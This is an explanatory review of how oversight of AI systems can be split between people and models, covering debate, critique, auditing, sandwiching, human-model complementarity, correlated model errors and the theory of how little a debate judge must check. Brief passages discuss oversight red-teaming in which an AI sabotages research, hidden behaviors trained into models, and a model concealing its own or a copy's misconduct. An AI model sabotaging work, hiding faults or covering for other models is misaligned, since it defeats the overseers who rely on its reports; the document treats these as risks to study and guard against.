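# Dividing the work of AI oversight between people and models

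## What jobs make up the oversight of an AI system, and how can they be shared?

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether its work is correct and safe, and deciding what to do when it is not. For much of the history of language models, people did this by hand. They read a model's answers and said which were better, and developers trained the next version of the model on those judgments. This method works as long as people have time to read the answers and can recognize bad ones.

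Time is the more pressing shortage, most clearly in software. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more work for reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They expect sheer volume to overwhelm human oversight long before models write anything that experts could not understand.

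Difficulty is a separate problem, because an overseer can read every line of a model's work and still miss what is wrong with it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, because "scalable" can also mean merely "over a large number of inputs". AISI describes the general strategy as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment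 is reliable. This requires dividing the overseer's work into separate jobs.

### Five jobs in one review

Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten an online shop's payment system, changing 40,000 lines in 300 files, and the shop must decide whether to use the new version.

Someone has to form hypotheses about what might be wrong. For example, an engineer who remembers an old outage might wonder whether a customer could receive the same refund twice if the connection drops at a bad moment. Nothing in the 300 files prompts that question. Once someone has asked it, the next job is exhaustive search, which means checking every file that touches refunds and simulating thousands of dropped connections to see whether any causes a double refund.

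A reviewer can check for consistency without suspecting any particular problem. For example, an agent might say that its change didn't touch the tax rules when one of the files alters them, or two functions that should round the same sum in the same way might give results a cent apart. Either mismatch is a reason to look closer.

By now there are 200 reports, many of them duplicates and some trivial. Summarizing means grouping and ranking them so that a busy person can take them in. The ranking matters because nobody will read about the double refund if it ends up as item 140. The last job is to give a verdict on whether the fault is real, whether it matters, and whether the new version goes live. When people give verdicts on only a small, chosen part of the material, their contribution is called sparse judgment.

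One engineer could do all five jobs on a small change, but combining them is risky on a large one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists, among the reasons oversight of AI agents fails, that the user must play several roles at once and that the mental effort is substantial. Handing everything to a model leaves different gaps. When Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over its past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but about two thirds would still have got through.

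### How much of a job to hand over

Engineers were classifying automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scale more useful by applying it to each function separately, so that a system might gather and analyze information by itself but leave the choice of action to a person. They also warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. An engineer who receives a model's list of suspected bugs reads the code differently from one without the list.

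Three levels are enough for oversight. In an automated job, a model does the work without anyone reviewing each result. In an assisted job, the model proposes, drafts or flags, and a person decides. In a reserved job, people do the work without a model's help. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels but says "augmented" instead of "assisted". The shop might automate the search for double refunds, use a model's help with the summary and reserve the verdict for people.

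A job that is officially assisted becomes automated in practice if the person accepts every draft without reading it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automated code reviewer used at OpenAI and call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### The main protocols

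A protocol fixes who does which job and in what order.

In consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, one model defends an answer while a less capable judge asks it questions. The judge has to guess what might be wrong, test that guess by questioning the model, and give the verdict, all without help. Experimenters often assign the model its answer, so that it argues for the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose itself.

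*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original design for debate, in which two opposing models each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because only one model can win, each has a reason to form hypotheses about the other's errors, search for them and point out contradictions. The judge only has to give the verdict, and reads one line of argument instead of everything that bears on the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a newer form called proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers a solution and defends it, another agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the solution.

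In critique, a model lists flaws in another model's output, with no back-and-forth between the two, and the judge reads the list and decides. The critic looks for the flaws and checks them, and usually also chooses what to look for.

Routing gives all the work on a case to either a person or a model, while the other protocols divide the jobs between them. Jain and colleagues, who call routing hybridization, accept a model's rating when the model is confident and send the remaining cases to people. The results therefore depend on the rule that assigns the cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) contrasts hybridization with decomposition, in which people and models take different parts of the same task.

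Auditing examines a whole model for bad behavior, while the other protocols usually judge one answer at a time. The division of jobs varies most in auditing. People may choose what to look for and have an auditing agent, a model equipped with tools, search for it. The agent may also choose its own targets and give people a finished report, so that they only decide the verdict.

In many experiments, the judge is a model instead of a person. Kenton and colleagues used weaker models in place of human judges, which is cheaper and quicker. The results show what a weak judge can do with help, but a tired or trusting human may behave differently.

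### How experimenters know the truth

To compare how many errors two arrangements catch, an experimenter must know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to use questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems, where tests show whether a solution works, and visual puzzles with a single correct grid. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering topics such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They required that at least 90% of the reference answers be right and that a screening model score below 70%, because a partner can add little to a judge that is already nearly perfect. Scores on this collection therefore reflect performance on hard cases, whereas ordinary work also includes many easy ones.

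Tests with planted errors come closer to real review. For CriticGPT, a critic model it presented in 2024, OpenAI had people insert bugs into code and then compare several critiques of it. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they could easily tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI also used naturally occurring bugs that a human trainer had caught earlier. Both kinds of test measure how many known faults a critic finds. They can't show whether a newly reported fault is real, so somebody has to check each new finding. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in tests of their own reviewer.

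Experimenters can also plant misbehavior. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and another team tries to find it. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its usual oversight catches the attempt. They object that the proposal, as originally described, tests automated monitors more than it tests the understanding of the people in charge.

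Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, imitates a future in which no expert can check the model. It needs a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including written material. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts examine the result and compare it with what they would have got from the model under their own supervision. The aim is to find a method that would work the first time, with no experts to correct it. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a group with no clinicians or medical texts trying to get a model to give only sound medical advice. Experts would check the group's result before any patient relied on it.

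Most studies simplify the design by replacing the experts with an answer key and having the non-experts talk to the model instead of retraining it. Bowman and colleagues made both changes in their own first trial. An answer key costs less than a panel of experts, but researchers cannot use it to measure how well an expert would have done with the same model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software requirements, where the non-expert user also cannot fully state what the software should do.

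### What counts as an improvement

The two kinds of errors of judgment are usually called false positives and false negatives, but these names cause confusion because their meanings depend on the task. For a code reviewer, a false positive is a reported bug that does not exist, and a false negative is a real bug that the reviewer missed. The meanings are reversed for a judge who marks answers as correct, so Elasky and colleagues count a false positive when the judge endorses a wrong answer. "False alarm" and "missed error" are safer terms because they mean the same thing in both tasks.

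Whether it is worse to miss an error or raise a false alarm depends on the use. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. For daily use, Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a noisy tool. They consider a comment worth showing if its expected benefit (the harm it would prevent times the chance that it is right) exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm (the damage times the chance that the comment is wrong).

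Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. It is possible only if they fail on different cases. Shi and colleagues measured this by giving the same items to committees of three people, working without assistance, and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Their figures divide the items as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
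| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People alone scored 62.5% and the model alone scored 65.3%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the model. This gain comes from the cases where people were right and the model was wrong. If there had been no such cases, the gain would be zero, however accurate people were. The most a real chooser could gain is 12.7 points, since no one knows beforehand who is right.

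The combination of a person and a model must be compared with whichever does better alone, because a weaker standard hides losses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with a model 69%, and the model alone 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues call this augmentation, an improvement on the person only. In classifying pictures of birds, the combination scored 90%, which is complementarity because it beat both people alone (81%) and the model alone (73%).

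Augmentation is the much more common result. In 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. In a follow-up on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a gain over people of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. Only 171 of the follow-up's 1,955 comparisons included the model working alone, so more than nine in ten could not have revealed a shortfall.

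Vaccaro and colleagues allow an exception to the stricter standard. They accept augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. The exception covers an overseer who suspects the model of deception, and who may reasonably give up some measured accuracy to keep a person involved.

In most of the older experiments, the model and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the last word. Only three gave people and models separate parts of the task by design, which is too few to draw conclusions from. The newer collection offers more evidence. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labor did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the model. They call the analysis exploratory. Experiments that divide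 the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and only controlled trials can show whether the division itself causes the gain.

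## How do people and models differ as learners, and which jobs suit each?

The usual proposal for dividing oversight gives people the hypotheses and a few verdicts, and gives models the searching and checking. It assumes that people are better at guessing what might be wrong from slight evidence, while machines are better at working through a lot of material. Engineers held much the same belief long before language models. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report with a list of what people and machines each did better:

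| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast and applying force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

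The proposal follows from the list, since forming hypotheses takes inductive reasoning (inferring a general rule from examples), reaching verdicts takes judgment, and searching is routine.

Researchers have criticized such lists for decades, as De Winter and Dodou recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) objected that the lists treat the strengths of people and machines as fixed, even though each new machine changes the work that people do. Fitts listed long-term recall as a human strength, which is plainly out of date now that a language model can draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), respondents credited AI with giving them more insights from other fields. But a model still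 can't recall what nobody wrote down, such as an outage that only one engineer remembers.

### Learning an unfamiliar system

Inductive reasoning is the most important entry for the proposal, and ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known recent test of it. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens.

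Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), penalizes wasted moves in its scoring. The score for a level is the ratio of the human action count to the model's, squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human reference took 10 gets 1%. The reference comes from 486 members of the public. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten newcomers tried each game, and the organizers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. Only players who completed a level count toward its reference, so the reference is a higher standard than the average participant's performance.

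A Fitts-style list drawn up in March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 launched, would have been wrong by September. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the same kind of setup, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected efficient use of actions to keep separating people from AI. In the newest results, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

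Playing these games is more like learning how a payment system works than guessing how it might fail, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The action counts also show little about how people reach their guesses. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) includes recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, which could be used to study this.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people and models on a smaller problem where every hypothesis can be counted. A machine lights up when the right objects are on it. Four objects give 16 possible sets of causes, and the machine may light up for any one of the causes or only for all of them together, which makes 32 hypotheses. If every test halved the list, five tests would be enough.

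When the machine needed all of its causes at once, 34 of 51 people found both the objects and the rule. GPT-5, a 2025 model, did so in 22 of 24 runs, but the other five models did worse than people, and one of them succeeded only once. The people who succeeded averaged 11.2 tests, and GPT-5 averaged 10.4. The average person therefore had no advantage over GPT-5, but the six best people needed fewer tests, averaging 8.5.

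Another group in the same study proposed tests but then saw the results of somebody else's. Only 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched another person's tests and 69% of those who ran their own. Forming hypotheses seems to have hurt people when the tests they saw were designed to answer different questions. An overseer who asks about double refunds and gets back a general bug report may be in a similar position. If people are to supply the hypotheses, the model should run the tests they ask for and show them those results.

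### Looking where nothing points

The engineer's question about refunds was valuable because nothing in the code prompted it. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether AI agents look in places that the existing evidence gives them no reason to suspect. The agents had to find the equation behind a set of measurements. The true curve had a narrow peak covering 7% of one input's range, and the starting data did not cover it. In each of 12 rounds, each agent proposed equations and chose two new measurements.

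Choosing measurements at random would hit the peak region in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol in one. Both had fitted smooth curves to the early data, and those curves agreed across the gap in that data. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring where its leading equations disagreed most, so it used its measurements to distinguish between nearly identical curves. A rule that used no hypotheses and always measured the middle of the widest untested interval reached the peak region in every trial.

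The agents were much better at following up a surprise. In a larger set of trials, Sonnet solved all ten in which it measured three or more positions across the peak. It struggled to decide where to look before it had any clue.

Cang did not test people, and there is no reason to assume that they would have done well. In a 1960 experiment, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase, so someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" and tried only triples like 8, 10, 12 would keep hearing yes without learning that the guess was wrong. Six of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement, and 21 got it eventually. For every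 triple that fitted their current guess, those six had tried 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found the same preference for confirming tests. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Advice designed for people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised the average from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also found, over 1,200 games, that this preference strongly predicted failure.

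We can't rely on a person's hypotheses to cover a model's blind spots, because people and models both tend to test what they already believe. Part of the model's search should therefore follow a simple coverage rule, such as running every refund function under every kind of network failure, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

### A surplus of hypotheses

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence that models can come up with good ideas. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Such proofs take more than routine steps, because the prover has to guess which intermediate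 claims are worth trying.

But people had stated all three problems long before. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team describes the year's achievement as working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes result. Someone would first have to formalize a question like "Is anything wrong with this payment system?", for example by asking whether a dropped connection can cause a second refund.

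Models have a mixed record on less formal questions. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), AI agents had to propose mechanisms to explain scientific data. On one of the benchmark's two measures, the best agent scored 22.7 points below a reference explanation on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. By contrast, *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system that proposed theories of how people interpret language and tested them in experiments with 1,659 participants. Its theories predicted behavior better than the textbook theories it started from.

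Even when models' hypotheses are good, someone has to test them. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the problem then becomes choosing which hypotheses to test, and that the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much uncertainty the result would remove. In its example of Google's Co-Scientist, which ranks biomedical hypotheses, experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

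The backlog should be smaller where testing is easy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that mathematics and theoretical computer science will speed up first because software can check the results. Ordinary code review has this advantage only in part. A model can simulate a thousand dropped connections for very little money, but deciding whether an odd pattern in an agent's behavior is misconduct or clumsiness takes longer.

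Scientists already divide their work with models more finely than the usual proposal does. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring broad directions, the scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. These are habits, and the scientists may be wrong about where their own ideas are better. Still, an overseer could similarly ask a model for a long list of possible faults, add any it missed and choose which to pursue.

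### Applying a rule steadily

Early language models were better at inferring rules from examples, which Fitts assigned to people, than at applying them, which he assigned to machines. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave models a few examples of a hidden rule, such as a way of transforming lists of numbers, and asked for candidate rules. The models proposed good ones, especially when a separate program tested the candidates against the examples and the model revised those that failed. But the models often made mistakes when applying rules to new cases, including rules they had just proposed.

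Developers have largely worked around this by having models write and run programs. In Frieder's system (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026), agents turn each guessed rule for a visual puzzle into code and test it. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series.

Models still slip when they work without such tools. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In 132 of the wrong answers, a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of those, it worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. The smallest, fastest models made 111 of the 132 slips, which is awkward for exhaustive search because those are the models a company would most like to run over thousands of files.

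Kelly and colleagues designed the test mainly to measure steadiness. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
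| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

Small differences in accuracy on a single try matter a lot when every answer must be right. An error rate of 2.2% would mean about seven mistakes over the 300 files of the payment system.

The middle column shows how much retrying helps each model. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three, often succeeds on a second or third attempt, so running it several times and comparing the answers would expose many of its errors. GPT-6.2 Astra gains almost nothing from retries because it fails on the same questions each time. Repetition therefore helps least with the best models, whose remaining errors look consistent across runs.

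People aren't steady either. When *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) re-asked people questions they had got wrong, their second answers agreed only moderately with their first. People also miss more during long, dull work. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

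People search worst when what they are looking for is rare, as serious faults are in a mature codebase. A model can start afresh on each file and give the last one the same attention as the first. This is a stronger reason to give exhaustive search to models than any claim about their intelligence.

The amount of output people have to read afterward also matters. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI. The AI Worked* (2026) followed three teams working under time pressure with AI assistants. Of 33 logged exchanges, the teams accepted one and recorded no decision on 27. This is anecdotal evidence from only three teams, but all three complained that they had no time to take in what the models produced.

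### Remembering during the job

A person who reviews a system for a month gets to know it without any special arrangement, and human raters improve with practice. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns has to be stored in its context (the text it is currently processing) or in files. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the context fills up.

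The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and by compressing long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% also depends on such a setup. With only the notes it chose to carry forward, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2%.

The higher-scoring setup is harder to oversee because it preserves reasoning that, according to ARC Prize, outsiders cannot see. The standard setup leaves notes that anyone can read, including a record of what the model believes about each game. A company might reasonably accept a less capable searcher so that people can read what it ruled out and why.

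### When models make the same mistakes

Adding a second model to catch the faults a first one misses helps much less than its accuracy suggests if the two tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each model misses 10% of 200 faults. If their misses are unrelated, about two faults will escape both. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, ten will.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure this overlap. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree often merely by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

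(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure comes to 0.46, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version uses the probabilities a model gives to each option instead of just its final choice.)

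Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one large set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

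The pattern persists in models from late 2026. In one family of spatial puzzles from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Across families where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on variants at random.

People and models tend to struggle with different tasks. On Kelly and colleagues' candidate questions, people did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on vision, while models did best on logic and arithmetic and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The questions were elementary puzzles that the researchers chose because some model had failed them, so the figure may not apply to code review. But it supports using people as a second check even where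 they are less accurate than models, since combining the two helps only on cases where they differ.

### The best use of scarce human hours

Even if the model is better at every job, there may still be a best use for a person's time, because the model can't do everything at once. Economists call this principle comparative advantage.

A lead about a possible fault is useful only if the model or an engineer follows it up. In an hour, the model can produce 6 good leads or follow up 30 by searching the code. An engineer can produce 3 or follow up 1. The shop has paid for 10 hours of the model's time and has 4 hours of an engineer's time.

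| Arrangement | Model's hours on leads | Model's hours on searching | Leads followed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.33 | 1.67 | 50 |
| Engineer searches | 8.44 | 1.56 | about 50.7 |
| Engineer produces leads | 8 | 2 | 60 |

The model is twice as fast as the engineer at producing leads but 30 times as fast at searching. In the time each takes to produce a lead, the model could do five searches and the engineer only a third of one. The engineer should therefore produce leads, even though the model is faster at that too.

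The example also shows how weak this argument can be. Two more hours of the model's time would raise its total from 50 to 60 without the engineer. If those two hours cost less than four of the engineer's, the shop would do better to buy them. Comparative advantage is a guide to using the hours one has, but it doesn't guarantee that they are worth their price. As models get cheaper, the case for human hypotheses has to rest on leads that more model time would not produce, such as the one from the undocumented outage.

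### Skill and trust

There are two reasons to reserve a job for people: they may do it better, or the model may be unsafe to rely on for it. These reasons call for different evidence. A fair comparison of accuracy can settle whether people are more skilled, though the result may no longer hold after the next model release, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. Accuracy on honest test questions can't show whether a model would conceal its own misconduct or that of a copy of itself, and a more skilled model might conceal it better.

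Distrust of a model matters more for some jobs than for others. If a model reports a double refund, an engineer can reproduce the fault without trusting the model. If it reports that it searched everywhere and found nothing, the engineer must either trust the report or repeat the search. A person can also judge each hypothesis on a model's list, but can't tell from the list what the model left off. People who distrust a model can still let it search, provided that they add some targets of their own, plant a few faults to see whether it reports them, and don't treat the absence of reported faults as evidence that the system is safe.

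## In theory, how little does a human judge have to check?

A judge can settle a dispute about a very large piece of work by checking one small part of it, if someone else finds the right part. Debate relies on this, and theorists have worked out how small the part can be.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose one model, the defender, claims that the shop's new payment system never pays a refund twice. A second model, the challenger, replies that it will pay twice if the connection drops just after the bank has paid. The defender answers that every request carries an identification number, and that the bank refuses any request whose number it has already received. The challenger answers that the bank deletes these numbers after 24 hours, while the shop's system keeps retrying for 48 hours. An engineer can settle the matter by looking up two settings, without reading any of the 300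 files.

A full review would cover every function and every way it could fail. The debate follows a single line of argument through those possibilities. In the design that Irving and colleagues proposed, one line can stand for the rest because each debater picks its strongest reply at every turn. If the defender survives the challenger's best objection, it would have survived the weaker ones too. The design depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

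The same narrowing works for a dispute over how many prime numbers are below 1,048,576. The correct count is 82,025. Suppose the defender claims 82,026. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and because the two counts have to add up to its total, at least one of them is wrong. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, and the defender has to split that half again. At each split, the judge only checks that the two counts add up to the disputed one. After 20 halvings, only one number is left in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

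Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to estimate which questions a judge could settle this way. A judge with limited time who works alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If a model supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as in a sudoku. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range of questions. With enough rounds, the range includes every problem in a class called PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a long board game under perfect play.

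### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

They treat the disputed question as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit with 1,048,576 gates searches the shop's records and outputs 1 if it finds a double refund. The defender claims the output is 0, and the challenger claims it is 1.

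In cross-examination, the defender first writes down the output of every gate, more than a million bits in all. The challenger then names one gate and claims that its output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, looks up the three values that the defender wrote for it (two inputs and an output) and compares them with the rule for that type of gate. For example, the defender loses if they wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 1 outputs 0. If the values follow the rule, the challenger loses. The challenger can also win by pointing to the final gate if the defender wrote a 1 there, because that contradicts the defender's own claim.

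If the true output is 0, the defender can write down the true value of every gate, and the challenger will have no error to point to. If the true output is 1, the defender must either admit this by writing a 1 at the final gate or get some gate wrong, because a record in which every gate followed from its inputs would end in a 1.

The judge needs 20 bits to learn which gate the challenger means, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and 3 more for the values. For a circuit of any size, the bound is

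log₂(number of gates) + 3

so this dispute takes 23 bits. A circuit with a billion gates would take 33.

A cleverer protocol could not reduce the judge's reading by much. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, could end up reading any of at most 1,023 different bits. If the verdict could depend on any one of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes about 20 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that a judge who checks at random and tolerates some errors can read at most about three fewer bits.

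Their main theorem is that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of reads the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's work. If the original debate left the judge with a long calculation at the end, the defender does it instead and writes out the steps, and the challenger points to any wrong step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge would have to read around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure is optimistic, because the theorem allows the number of bits to be a multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. If the judge's final calculation took as many steps as the cube of the input's length, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

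Only the judge's work shrinks this much. The defender model still has to write out a million values, and the challenger model still has to go through them all.

### What the judge relies on

Without a challenger, a judge who checked gates at random would have to check 90% of them for a 90% chance of finding the bad one, if there were only one. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger finds any flaw that exists. Real challengers will miss some flaws, and two copies of one model may well miss the same ones, given how much models' errors overlap.

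The theorem supports only half of the usual proposal for dividing oversight. It shows that a person could give very few verdicts, but the hypothesis about where the fault lies comes from the challenger, which is a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies an arrangement in which a person chooses what to check and a single model answers. In its example, an organizer checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule. If there are 200 requirements and one conflict, the check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Someone with a good idea of where to look may do far better, but a theorem can't assume this. Still, the mathematics of cross-examination is the same whoever finds the flaw, so the engineer who remembers the old outage could act as a second challenger.

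The task must also break into steps that a judge can check one at a time. Irving and colleagues give cases where this is difficult. When a judgment adds up the weights of many pieces of evidence, the challenger can dispute a single entry, but people often weigh evidence in ways that they can't write down. Chance events are also difficult. Suppose the defender claims that a fair coin came up heads 100 times in a row. Each flip is plausible by itself, so the challenger can't point to a faulty step, even though the whole sequence is implausible. An agent's misconduct could similarly be a series of choices that each have an innocent explanation.

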